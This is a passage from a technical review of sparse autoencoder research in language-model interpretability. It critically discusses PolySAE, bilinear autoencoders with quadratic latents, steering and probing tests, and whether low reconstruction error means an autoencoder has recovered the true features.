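| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59 → 1.65 | 1.58 → 1.68 | 1.69 → 1.64 |

PolySAE has more error in seven of the twelve comparisons, the same in two, and less in three, all three with Matryoshka. The largest clear increase is 6%, for BatchTopK on Gemma. The errors for Pythia-410M are given to two decimal places, which is too few to tell how large the change is. Koromilas and colleagues fairly describe the reconstruction as comparable. But if a lack of products explained much of what linear decoders miss, one might expect adding products to lower the error, and in most comparisons it did not.

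PolySAE becomes a linear decoder when λ₂ and λ₃ are zero, so its lowest possible error cannot be higher than a linear decoder's. Its extra error must come from training, and the experiments with different ranks (the numbers of squares and cubes) support this. Koromilas and colleagues tried 25 combinations of ranks between 64 and 768 on GPT-2. A decoder with more squares and cubes can do everything that a smaller one can, yet 64 of each gave the lowest error, 0.55, while 768 of each gave 0.59 and one intermediate combination gave 0.79. The standard TopK autoencoder had a lower error than all 25, at 0.52.

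The following explanations of what goes wrong in training are inferred. The initial values may be part of the problem, since λ₂ starts at −0.5 and λ₃ at 0.5. The decoder therefore begins by adding squares and cubes of random combinations, and has to learn to make them useful or suppress them. Squares and cubes also grow quickly when latents are large, which may make the gradients less stable. The QR step could also interfere, because it changes U after each update without adjusting C₁ to match, which disturbs the linear dictionary.

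The encoder may also be a problem. A one-step encoder already produces imperfect codes for a linear decoder, and the best code for a polynomial decoder is harder to find because the value of each latent depends on the others. Researchers could separate these explanations by starting from a trained linear autoencoder with λ₂ and λ₃ set to zero. The error would start at the linear level, and they could compare any further fall with the fall from giving the linear decoder the same amount of extra training.

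The improvement with Matryoshka might be a real benefit of products. The smallest part of a nested dictionary has to reconstruct the activation with few latents, so it would benefit most from a decoder that can represent more with each one. But the improvements are as small as the losses elsewhere, and ruling out chance would require repeated training runs.

### Probing gains

The main result in PolySAE's favour comes from sparse probing. For each of six datasets, Koromilas and colleagues chose the latent whose average value differed most between two classes, then trained a classifier on that latent alone. They scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows results averaged over the three selection methods. The last column is calculated from how much each design improved when the classifier could use five latents.

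| Model | Standard, one latent | PolySAE, one latent | Advantage, one latent | Advantage, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

The average advantage with one latent is about 8 points, and PolySAE scored higher in 65 of the 72 individual comparisons. The advantage is smallest on Gemma, the largest model tested, where most of it comes from a 16.5-point gain on Europarl, a collection of parliamentary proceedings in several languages. The average gain on the other five datasets was 0.7 points, and with BatchTopK the score for sentiment in Amazon reviews fell from 71.1 to 56.4. With five latents, the advantage on Gemma almost disappears.

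The classifiers read only the code, which comes from the same kind of encoder in both designs, so any benefit from the products must come from changing what the encoder learns. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the higher-order terms handle variation between contexts, so that each latent can represent one meaning. This would explain why a single latent does better and why GPT-2 gains less from four more. It would also fit a further test in which they varied the number of active latents from 4 to 128 and the dictionary size from about 2,000 to 16,000. PolySAE scored higher throughout, its lead was larger when more latents were active, and its scores depended less on dictionary size.

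However, PolySAE's training differs from standard training in several ways besides the products, including the shared projection and the QR step, and any of these could change the latents. Probing scores are also limited evidence about features, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that partly random, frozen autoencoders could match trained ones on such tests.

Koromilas and colleagues also measured how far apart the two classes' latent values were, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that values in one distribution would have to move to reproduce the other. It was mostly 2 to 10 times as large for PolySAE. But the distance depends on the scale of the latents. If every latent were three times as large and the decoder weights shrank to compensate, the distance would triple, even though the reconstruction and the overlap between the classes would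 stay the same. The probing scores don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of separation.

### Whether the products represent combinations

To find out what the quadratic term had learned, Koromilas and colleagues defined the strength of each pair of latents in the TopK version for GPT-2 as λ₂ times the length of q_ij. They counted how often each pair was active together in a million web documents. Among the 10,000 latents with the most total activity, which form about 50 million pairs, the correlation between strength and co-occurrence was 0.06. For the standard autoencoder, the correlation between the covariance of two latents and their co-occurrence was 0.82.

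The contrast between 0.06 and 0.82 is less informative than it looks. Covariance is largely a measure of co-occurrence. If two on-or-off latents are each active on 1% of tokens and together on 0.5%, their covariance is 0.005 − 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0049, almost exactly the rate at which they occur together. Strength depends only on the decoder's weights, and even random weights should have a correlation near zero with co-occurrence. So the 0.06 shows that the strengths are not a copy of co-occurrence statistics, but not that they represent meaningful combinations.

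The examples are more persuasive. Latents for "star" and "coffee" are both active on "Starbucks", and latents for "administration" and the ending "-ers" are both active on "Administrators". In "weight train", where the meaning of "train" depends on "weight", a latent for trains and railways is active together with one for diet and fitness. The cubic term has similar examples, such as "-ing", "stock" and "invest" on the name Investing.com. The standard autoencoder often has a broader latent in the same places. On "Starbucks" it has one for Apple and Google, which seems a reasonable way to represent a well-known company.

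Koromilas and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check a larger sample, 70,000 of the roughly 292,000 pairs with non-negligible strength. For each pair, they gave the model the words that most activate each latent and sentences in which both latents were active, and it rated how well the sentences matched the combined concept. It scored 8,550 pairs (12%) above 0.9.

The other 88% scored lower, so clear combinations are a minority even among pairs with some interaction. The sentences also came from places where both latents were active, so a pair could score well just because both topics were present. For example, a sentence about Canadian oil matches "Canada and oil" whether or not the decoder multiplies the two latents. Interpreting the 12% would require knowing how often pairs with no interaction pass the same test.

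### The steering test

Koromilas and colleagues also tried to steer GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts taken from PolySAE's examples. For each concept, they wrote 12 neutral prompts and added a multiple of d_i + d_j, the sum of the pair's two atoms, to the residual stream at every token. They then checked where the word for the combined concept ranked among the model's predictions.

Steering with PolySAE's atoms raised the target word's rank in 230 of 324 cases and lowered it in three. Averaged over prompts, PolySAE beat the standard autoencoder on 21 of the 27 concepts. Its summed atoms were also closer to a direction estimated from sentences with and without the concept, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.31 for the standard autoencoder.

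But the intervention added only the first-order directions, d_i + d_j, and not the product vector q_ij, so the test can't show that q_ij carries the combined meaning. It shows that PolySAE's linear atoms were better for steering than the standard ones, at least for concepts found with PolySAE. A direct test would add q_ij by itself, or compare steering with and without it.

The choice of target word matters too. For "Canada" and "oil", the target was "Keystone", and the prompt was an incomplete sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline project. The unsteered model's completion was the Trans-Pacific Partnership, while steering with PolySAE's atoms gave "Keystone XL" and steering with the standard atoms gave "Trans Mountain pipeline". Trans Mountain is a Canadian oil pipeline, so the standard atoms had also combined the two concepts, even though the example counts in PolySAE's favour.

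### Interactions after a linear decoder

Two atoms can have a combined effect on the output even if the decoder only adds them, because the later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron in a later layer outputs zero unless its input exceeds 1, and each of two atoms adds 0.6 to that input. Neither atom activates the neuron alone, but together they do, because they bring its input to 1.2. A combined effect on behaviour is therefore not evidence that the activation contains a product.

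Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how common such effects are. They took the 16 most active latents on a prompt, removed the contributions of many subsets from the activation while leaving the rest of it, including the residual error, in place, and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They then fitted two models to the results, one that adds up an effect for each latent and one that also has a term for each pair, and tested both on held-out subsets.

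They did this for three language models and six behaviours, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Adding up single effects ranked the subsets almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Including pair terms raised this to 0.996 and helped in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. Pair terms also did better than the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms.

Interactions mattered much more in steering. With 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, added in 1,024 combinations, single effects predicted the ranking of the model's responses on a set of exam questions with a correlation of only 0.59. Including pair terms raised the correlation to 0.78. The effects may add up less well in steering because it adds directions that the text did not activate, perhaps at unusual strengths.

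Ma and colleagues also replaced the latents' contributions with random mixtures of them that had the same sum and spanned the same subspace. In all 18 cases, single effects explained less of the behaviour for the mixtures than for the original latents. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, single effects left 12% of the variation unexplained for the mixtures, compared with 2% for the original latents. So the latents of linear autoencoders are fairly good units for predicting behaviour, even though their effects don't simply add. Across six autoencoders for one model, reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how well single effects predicted the results.

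### Adding products to an existing autoencoder

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, multiply coordinates of the input instead of latents. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, multiplies latents, as PolySAE does, but uses a separate module to do so and adds its output to that of an ordinary decoder.

The module is a neural factorization machine, a design that gives each latent i a short vector v_i and computes

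½[(Σ z_i v_i)² − Σ (z_i v_i)²],

with the squares taken entry by entry. The second sum removes the squares of single latents, so only products of different latents remain, unlike in PolySAE. A small network then turns the result into a correction to the reconstruction. The module also has a linear part, which is a second weighted sum of the latents.

Claflin first trained a TopK autoencoder with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, using 5 million tokens, and then trained the module to predict the autoencoder's residual error. With 250 active latents, the module lowered the error on new text by 23%, from 0.367 to 0.281. But the linear part accounted for 95.5% of the correction's size, and the products for only 4.5%.

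Training the autoencoder and the module together worked better, reducing the error by 41%, from 0.275 for the autoencoder alone to 0.162. Claflin also measured the KL divergence caused by inserting the reconstruction and tested the two parts of the module separately.

| Parts of the module in use | Reduction in KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Linear part only | 50.9% |
| Products only | 8.6% |
| Both | 51.9% |

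The products add one percentage point once the linear part is present. Claflin emphasises that the products alone achieve about a sixth of the total improvement with only 3% of the parameters, but notes that their gains largely overlap with those from the linear part.

The linear part's large contribution is puzzling because it can't represent anything that the ordinary decoder couldn't. Both take weighted sums of the same latents, so their weights could be added together to make a single linear decoder. The contribution suggests that the original decoder was not the best linear decoder for its codes, perhaps because training was short or, in the first experiment, because the autoencoder was trained with 1,024 active latents and then run with 250. The systems being compared also differ in size, since the module holds about 32% of the combined system's 496 million parameters.

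The products were also hard to interpret. Claflin trained a second sparse autoencoder on the product module and looked for latents that responded to combinations of formality and emotion. Changing the most sensitive of its 7,500 latents shifted the model's preference for certain words in a way that depended on both properties together (p = 0.027). This is modest evidence because the latent was picked from so many. Such effects can also arise in later layers, although changing the linear weights did not produce one here. The texts that activated these second-level latents most strongly were mostly words like "that" and closing parentheses, which gave little indication of what the latents meant.

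## Autoencoders that reconstruct pairwise products

PolySAE and Claflin's module multiply latents, but both still reconstruct the activation x. A bilinear autoencoder instead reconstructs the table of all products of two coordinates of x. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* presented a version of this design in October 2025. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, May 2026) added a theory of what its latents can detect and tested it on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

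### Quadratic latents

For an activation with n numbers, the target is the n-by-n matrix X = xxᵀ, whose entry in row a and column b is x_a·x_b. If x = (2, 1), the rows of X are (4, 2) and (2, 1). Each latent is a weighted sum of these entries, known as a quadratic form:

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx

Wᵢ is a symmetric matrix of weights. In the simplest case, the encoder takes the dot products of x with two learned directions, lᵢ and rᵢ, and multiplies the results. This operation comes from the gated linear unit, a layer in many current language models that passes one linear map of its input through an activation function and multiplies the result by a second linear map. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues found in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that such a layer still works well without the activation function. The layer is then a polynomial, which researchers can analyse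 from its weights without running any text through the model.

A quadratic latent is a nonlinear function of x but a linear function of X. The decoder reuses the encoder's matrices as its atoms:

X̂ = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z_m W_m

The decoder is again linear, but in a much larger space. For x = (2, 1), two latents that compute x₁² and x₂² have values 4 and 1, and the reconstruction has these values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It misses the two off-diagonal entries, which are both 2, so the squared error is 8 out of a total squared length of 25. A third latent, proportional to x₁x₂, would supply them.

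A bilinear autoencoder has far fewer latents than there are products to reconstruct, so unlike an ordinary sparse autoencoder, it cannot copy its input even without a sparsity penalty. Activations in the smallest Qwen 3.5 model have 1,024 entries, which give 524,800 distinct pairwise products, while Dooms and colleagues use 8,192 latents. The whole autoencoder is a linear map from X to X̂, so if the matrices Wᵢ could be anything and there were no sparsity penalty, principal component analysis of X (without subtracting the mean) would give the lowest error.

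### Training without building the matrix

Written out in full, 8,192 matrices of this size would contain 8.6 billion numbers. Training avoids this by expanding the squared error:

‖X − X̂‖² = Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼKᵢⱼ − 2Σᵢ zᵢ² + ‖x‖⁴

Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of Wᵢ and Wⱼ, taken entry by entry. For latents that multiply two dot products, Kᵢⱼ equals (lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ), so it can be computed from the directions alone. In the two-latent example, K is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so the formula gives 17 − 34 + 25 = 8, as before.

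This is a version of the kernel trick, a standard way to compute dot products in a high-dimensional space without constructing the vectors. Processing K in pieces during training keeps memory use close to that of an ordinary autoencoder, but computation grows with the square of the number of latents. This is manageable with 8,192 latents, where training takes about 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. With 16 million latents, as in the largest GPT-4 dictionary, K would have over 250 trillion entries.

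The same formula makes it possible to rank latents by importance with little computation. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* adds up the errors from using only the first latent, the first two, and so on up to the full set. This resembles a Matryoshka loss with a nested dictionary at every possible size, but it only requires multiplying each entry of K by a fixed weight. With this ordering, the first latents reconstruct much more on their own, but the full set has a higher error than it would without the ordering.

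### A sparsity penalty that ignores scale

To avoid the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, Dooms and colleagues penalise Hoyer density, which depends only on how unevenly a latent's values are spread over the tokens in a batch:

density = (‖zᵢ‖₁/‖zᵢ‖₂ − 1) / (√N − 1)

Here zᵢ is the list of one latent's values on N tokens, ‖zᵢ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and ‖zᵢ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

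| Values on four tokens | Density |
|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.26 |
| 30, 10, 0, 0 | 0.26 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

The penalty stays the same if all the values are multiplied by ten, so it doesn't cause shrinkage or push latents towards zero on every token. The May 2026 version also subtracts a learned offset from each latent before computing the penalty, so a latent that stays near some constant on most tokens counts as sparse.

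Even when density is low, nearly every latent has a non-zero value on every token, because the encoder has no threshold. As a rough guide, a latent that is equally strong on a fraction p of tokens and zero on the rest has a density of about √p. In the 2025 experiments on Qwen3-0.6B, an earlier model, the average density of 16,384 latents fell from 0.6 to 0.2 without increasing the error. A density of 0.2 corresponds to p = 4%, or about 650 active latents per token. This fits the finding from the same experiments that a bilinear encoder with a TopK rule needed more than 500 active latents to reach a competitive error. Most work on ordinary sparse autoencoders uses far fewer active latents.

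### Atomic, composite and quadratic latents

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every autoencoder design assumes something about how concepts are arranged, and that this assumption limits which concepts the autoencoder can detect. A ReLU latent, for example, is active on one side of a plane. Dooms and colleagues define three levels of quadratic latent, each more flexible than the last, and work out the regions where each is active.

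| Level | Permitted W | Boundary of the region where the latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | wwᵀ, for a single direction w | Two parallel planes |
| Composite | Weighted sum of a few such matrices | Usually an ellipsoid or hyperboloid |
| Quadratic | Any symmetric matrix | Any quadric centred on zero |

An atomic latent equals (w·x)². If it counts as active above a threshold τ, it is inactive in the symmetric slab between the planes w·x = −√τ and w·x = √τ, and active on either side.

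Dooms and colleagues prove that for random activations of length 1, (w·x)² exceeds a threshold far less often than w·x exceeds the same threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 in 1,024 dimensions, the ratio of the two probabilities is about 10⁻⁵⁶. They conclude that quadratic latents are naturally much sparser, but the same threshold is stricter for a quadratic latent, because (w·x)² is above 0.5 only when w·x is above 0.71 or below −0.71. If the linear latent's threshold were raised to 0.71, the quadratic latent would be active twice as often as the linear one.

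A composite latent adds or subtracts several squares. If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the sum (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² has a circular boundary in the plane they span, and the latent is active outside the circle. With more directions and unequal weights, the boundary becomes an ellipsoid. Dooms and colleagues describe such a sum as detecting w₁ and w₂ together, though a large enough value along either one alone activates the latent. The difference (w₁·x)² − (w₂·x)² has a hyperbola as its boundary and detects the first direction without the second. For example, it equals 3.75 when the dot products are 2 and 0.5, but 0 when both are 2.

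In the experiments, the encoder computes 16,384 products and then mixes them into 8,192 latents. The composite level allows only 0.1% of the mixing weights to be non-zero, which leaves about 16 products per latent on average, though the number for each latent is learned. The quadratic level allows all the mixing weights to be non-zero. The atomic level has no mixing, but its implementation lets lᵢ and rᵢ differ. Its latents can therefore be negative and are slightly more flexible than the table suggests.

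Composite latents are meant for concept manifolds. Dooms and colleagues argue that a circle needs only one composite latent built from two directions, whereas a linear autoencoder would need several atoms. One composite latent is enough to detect the circle, but not to reconstruct it. If u and v are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the circle's plane, the latent (u·x)² + (v·x)² has the same value at every point on the circle, so it does not indicate where on the circle a point lies. The best reconstruction from this latent alone is ½(uuᵀ + vvᵀ), which misses half the squared length of xxᵀ. Full reconstruction takes three latents, for the two squares and the product (u·x)(v·x). A block from a block-sparse featurizer, by contrast, records the position in its two latents. To find the position with a composite latent, a researcher has to project the original activation onto the plane.

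### What the target leaves out

Since (−x)(−x)ᵀ = xxᵀ, an activation and its negative have the same target, and no quadratic latent can distinguish them. Dooms and colleagues consider this an advantage when both ends of a line represent one concept, because an ordinary autoencoder needs two latents for the line. It is a disadvantage when the ends represent different things, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy network, where pairs of unrelated features pointed in opposite directions and an atomic latent would merge each pair.

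However, X loses only the overall sign of x and still shows whether two coordinates have the same sign. If every activation has a component of about 10 along some direction v, the product (v·x)(r·x) is about 10(r·x), which behaves like an ordinary linear latent and keeps the sign of r·x. Language models' activations often share such a large component, so latents that combine two different directions could in principle recover most signs.

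A more practical difficulty is that the decoder returns a matrix, not an activation. X̂ usually cannot be written as x̂x̂ᵀ for any vector x̂. Researchers could take the best-fitting vector and choose its sign, but this adds error. Without such a step, they can't insert the reconstruction into the model and measure how much the model's loss increases.

### Why errors in the two spaces differ

A reconstruction error looks larger, relative to the target, when measured on xxᵀ than on x. If x = (3, 1) and its reconstruction is x̂ = (3, 0), the squared error is 1, which is 10% of the squared length of x. The rows of xxᵀ are (9, 3) and (3, 1), while those of x̂x̂ᵀ are (9, 0) and (0, 0). The squared error is now 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, which is 19% of the sum of the squared entries of xxᵀ. The share is larger because the missing coordinate also affects its products with the coordinate that x̂ got right.

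In general, suppose x has length 1 and x̂ is an orthogonal projection that misses a fraction e of its squared length. Then ‖x̂‖² and x·x̂ both equal 1 − e, and

‖xxᵀ − x̂x̂ᵀ‖² = ‖x‖⁴ − 2(x·x̂)² + ‖x̂‖⁴ = 1 − (1 − e)² = 2e − e².

| Error in x | Error in xxᵀ |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 40% | 64% |

A fair comparison with an ordinary autoencoder therefore has to convert its error. The 2025 paper plotted the unconverted error of a TopK autoencoder and advised readers to roughly double it. Dooms and colleagues apply an exact conversion in the 2026 paper, which also covers reconstructions that are not projections. With s = ‖x − x̂‖² and x scaled to length 1, the error in the product space is

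S = ½(1 − ‖x̂‖²)² + s(1 + ‖x̂‖²) − ½s².

For a projection, this reduces to 2e − e². If the reconstruction has the same length as x, it becomes 2s − ½s², so an error of 10% turns into 19.5% instead of 19%.

The conversion puts both designs on the same scale, but the bilinear design still has an advantage because it was trained on that scale, while the TopK autoencoder was trained to minimise the error in x. The scale also differs from unexplained variance because its denominator, the squared length of X, includes whatever all activations share. If 90% of an activation's squared length lies along one common direction, a single latent for that direction reconstructs 81% of X's squared length.

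### Reconstruction results

Dooms and colleagues trained all three levels on every second layer of the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, using about 8 million tokens of web text. At each layer, the quadratic level had the lowest error and the atomic level the highest. Most of the bilinear autoencoders also had less error than a TopK autoencoder with 32 active latents after the conversion, though not at every layer. Results were similar on Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, except that both TopK and the bilinear designs did much worse on Llama. They attribute this to Llama's longer activations, which have 2,048 numbers and so about four times as many products, while the number of latents was the same.

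The three levels rank as expected, since each can represent everything the level below it can. The quadratic level also has 134 million mixing weights, while the composite level keeps about 134,000 of them. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* offers better evidence that combining products is useful. One variant combined 16,384 products into 2,048 mixtures and had less error than an autoencoder that used all 16,384 separately, except in the first few layers. Some of this gain could come from the mixing step correcting for overlap between products.

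The advantage over TopK is harder to interpret because the TopK decoder uses 32 numbers per token, while the bilinear decoder uses 8,192, eight times as many as the activation contains. Many of these are presumably close to zero, but unlike comparisons between ordinary designs, this one does not match the number of active latents. It shows that a fairly small set of quadratic latents can reconstruct the products well, but it does not show that they give a more efficient sparse code.

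Longer training reduces the error. In 2025, a larger autoencoder trained on 256 million tokens reached an error of 0.14 in the product space. A projection of x that missed about 7% of x's squared length would have the same product error.

### The rank and shape of the latents

The rank of Wᵢ is the number of independent directions that the latent uses. The eigenvectors of Wᵢ give those directions, and the eigenvalues give their weights. Dooms and colleagues examined the latents at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5 and found that five directions described most composite latents well. Many composite latents were close to one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated ones. The unrestricted quadratic latents nearly always had high rank, as expected, since nothing in their training rewards low rank. Dooms and colleagues conclude that low-dimensional structure appears only when the design requires it.

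To see what a latent represents, they project activations onto its three strongest eigenvectors and plot the points. One latent responds to mentions of the United States, with a small cluster for each token in "U.S.". Another places uses of "drug" among common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. A third takes opposite signs for "in" before a time and "in" before a place.

Dooms and colleagues take such plots as evidence that multi-dimensional structure is common, but they selected these examples by hand, and several directions can share a latent without forming one concept. One latent in an unselected sample from the 2025 work responded to "world" and "global" along one direction and to "believe" and "think" along another, and the two pairs probably have no deeper connection. Roughly half of the about 50 candidates inspected for that paper showed some nonlinear structure, while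 most concepts looked linear.

Neither paper tests whether the language model uses these structures, though Bhalla and colleagues ran such a test for their concept manifolds. Dooms and colleagues call causal ablation the most fruitful next step. Dooms and Gauderis describe the work as in its early days, with much still to verify, in *Bilinear Autoencoders*, a web page about the 2025 version.

### Agreement between trained models

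Because a bilinear autoencoder is a linear map from X to X̂, two of them can be compared exactly from their weights. If A and A′ are the matrices of the two maps, their overall similarity is

2 Tr(AᵀA′) / (‖A‖² + ‖A′‖²),

which equals 1 only if they give the same reconstruction for every input. A second measure pairs up the latents of the two autoencoders as well as possible and asks how closely the pairs match.

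Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders with different sparsity penalties on Qwen 3.5. Latent by latent, the autoencoders agreed on only 15% to 50% of their structure, but their overall similarity was above 90% when the penalties were close. In the 2025 experiments, autoencoders that differed only in random seed had an overall similarity above 99%. Single latents scored 0.5 to 0.6 across different penalties, but an autoencoder compared with itself scored only 0.65 to 0.8 on this measure, because its latents overlap.

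Both results can hold because different sets of latents can span the same subspace. If W₁ and W₂ are perpendicular and have unit length, then (W₁ + W₂)/√2 and (W₁ − W₂)/√2 give the same reconstructions, although each new latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with either old one. The sparsity penalty and the limits on W favour some sets over others, but apparently not strongly enough to determine a single set.

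Chance cannot explain the overall agreement, since two random subspaces of this size would overlap by less than 2%. But the bilinear objective is close to principal component analysis, which would also find nearly the same subspace each time. High agreement may therefore show mainly that the autoencoders learn the same statistics of the activations, and it would be expected even if no individual latent matched a feature.

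Dooms and colleagues respond that researchers should focus less on which set of latents is the true one and more on which is easiest to interpret. That is reasonable for questions about the whole subspace, but the plotted manifolds come from individual latents, so another training run might group the same directions differently and produce different plots. Individual latents in ordinary sparse autoencoders also vary between training runs.

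## Whether low error means the right features were found

The separate and absorbing dictionaries for "short" both reconstruct their activations perfectly, so low error alone can't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Researchers have tested whether low error indicates the right features by using synthetic data, where they know the true features, and by comparing ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones.

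### What would make the dictionary unique

Ignore the bias for a moment and write the reconstruction as Dz, where the columns of the matrix D are the atoms. For any invertible matrix A,

(DA)(A⁻¹z) = Dz,

so the dictionary DA with the code A⁻¹z gives the same reconstruction as the original pair. Squared error cannot separate them, but sparsity often can. Suppose two perpendicular features each occur on 10% of inputs, independently and at equal strength. The correct dictionary uses 0.2 latents per input on average. If both atoms turn by 45 degrees, an input with only one of the features needs both latents, and the average rises to 0.37, even if latents can be negative.

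This argument fails if the two features always occur together, because the rotated dictionary then needs only one latent, while the correct dictionary needs two. As *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. The data have to contain the features in different combinations, and often enough for training to pick up each one.

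The atoms also must not overlap too much. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, cite a theorem by Donoho and Elad about this. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two atoms. If an activation has a code with k active latents, no other code with k or fewer gives the same activation, provided that

k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

The subspace recovery theorem for blocks has the same limit on overlap, μ < 1/(2k − 1). For k = 20 active latents the limit is 0.026, and no dictionary of 16,384 atoms in GPT-2's 768 dimensions can stay below it.

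The theorem also assumes the dictionary is known, whereas an autoencoder has to learn it. For learned dictionaries, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a looser bound by Wu and Yu, which allows k to grow roughly as 1/μ². But this result only guarantees that the true dictionary is a local minimum, and training may never come near it. Finding the best dictionary is NP-hard in general, so training can fail even when the data have a unique answer.

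### Recovering 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues, who also designed OrtSAE, tested whether sparse autoencoders recover known features. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and made each activation by adding about 20 of them, at strengths near 1. They trained four autoencoder designs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match the number of features and roughly how many were active at once. The table shows the share of features that had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with at least one atom.

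| Design | All features equally common | Frequencies vary |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7% to 9% |

When all features were equally frequent, the three failing designs explained about 67% of the variance, yet BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. In the other version, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million activations to 6 in 100. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, so explained variance did not reflect that TopK had recovered around five times as many features as the others.

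The features they did recover were nearly all common ones, so the recovery percentages understate how much of the data those features cover. Because feature frequencies are so uneven, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. TopK therefore had the right atoms for almost everything in the data but still left 29% of the variance unexplained, probably because of its encoder. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, interference is severe. An active feature has a dot product of about 1 with the activation, but a few dozen inactive features exceed that by chance, so a one-step encoder will often pick the wrong latents even with a perfect dictionary.

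The test's feature directions are therefore unusually crowded, so it probably overstates how badly these designs fail on real activations. But TopK succeeded when all features were equally frequent, which shows that the data contained enough information to find them. (The Donoho–Elad theorem would give a guarantee here only for inputs with one active feature, because the largest overlap among so many random directions is about 0.5.) Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its fixed number of active latents leaves training fewer alternatives. BatchTopK uses almost the same rule and also minimizes squared error, so the large gap between the two suggests a problem in training rather than a basic limit of the design.

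### A larger synthetic benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* is closer to a language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Most of the features belong to trees, where a specific feature can occur only when its more general parent does, and features under the same parent never occur together. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that dictionaries for real models are also smaller than the number of features. One score measures how closely the atoms match the true directions, and another, F1, measures how well each latent detects its feature.

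Matryoshka autoencoders had the best scores on both measures, although they explained relatively little variance. Autoencoders with a matching pursuit encoder explained the most variance but scored poorly on both. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, the other designs explained less variance, as expected. The matching pursuit autoencoders explained more, but their feature scores fell. The matching pursuit encoder seems to use the accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error.

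No design recovered all the features. The best F1 was about 0.88, while classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974. Because every feature in this benchmark is a direction, *SynthSAEBench* concludes that the autoencoders are the bottleneck, not the linear representation hypothesis. That conclusion holds for the benchmark, but in a real model the autoencoders could fall short and the hypothesis could also be false.

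The two groups do not agree on which designs are best. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark. At an L0 of 20, TopK explained 90% of the variance with an average feature similarity of 0.64, against 77% and 0.31 for Matryoshka. JumpReLU and BatchTopK fell between them, in the same order on both measures, so lower error went with better recovery in that run. Their similarity score averages over the true features, while the benchmark's score averages over matched pairs. The training settings may also have differed. The matching pursuit result still shows that lower error can come with worse features.

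### When the correct dictionary has more error

The correct dictionary often does not have the lowest error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the simplest case, an autoencoder with a single latent and two perpendicular features. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 10%, and feature 2 never occurs alone. If the atom points along feature 1, the average squared error is 0.1. The error is lowest, at 0.07, when the atom tilts 17 degrees towards feature 2 and so matches neither feature. An L1 penalty does not prevent the tilt here, because tilting the atom does not make the latent active on more inputs.

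In feature hedging, a latent's decoder atom picks up a component of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. Any correlation between the two features is enough, and if the correlation is negative, so is the component. Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the squared error and gets worse in smaller dictionaries, so changing the dictionary size reduces one problem but worsens the other.

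To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, then continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If an old atom had contained part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They measured how far the old atoms moved along the directions of the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. Hedging was far stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it never reached zero, even with 65,536.

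Too low an L0 has a similar effect, even if every feature has its own latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made synthetic activations from 50 perpendicular features, with 11 active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered all of them. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, yet the squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct. They also proved that below the true L0 the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

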